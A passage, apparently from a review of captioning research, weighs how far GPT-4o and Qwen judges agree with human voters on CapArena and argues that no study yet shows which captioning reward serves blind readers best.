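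Even among ordinary models, GPT-4o rates some higher or lower than human voters do. Cheng and colleagues found that each model's share of wins under GPT-4o differed from its share under human voters by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Without draws, that would be about 9 points on the CapArena scale. They also tested a judge from the Qwen2.5-VL family, which matched the human votes on single pairs almost as often as GPT-4o did (62.5% against 62.8%). This result gives no reason to dismiss Qwen judges in general, but Cheng and colleagues did not test Qwen3-VL-32B.

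The most direct human evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, whose volunteers usually ranked PAGER above CapRL. But the volunteers did not rank captions from the starting model, so we can't tell from their rankings whether training on questions made captions better or worse to read.

Evidence from blind readers is even scarcer. Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues complained about missing information, which is a reason to reward coverage of details such as brand names, but not to prefer a caption of 400 tokens to one of 175. The high-resolution photographs in CapArena are also a poor substitute for the ones blind people take.

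A useful study would give blind participants captions from the same captioner before and after training on each reward. It could measure how quickly they find a needed fact, how often a false detail misleads them, and which caption they prefer. Neither BalCapRL nor CCCaption includes such a study, so their scores cannot show which reward serves blind people best.
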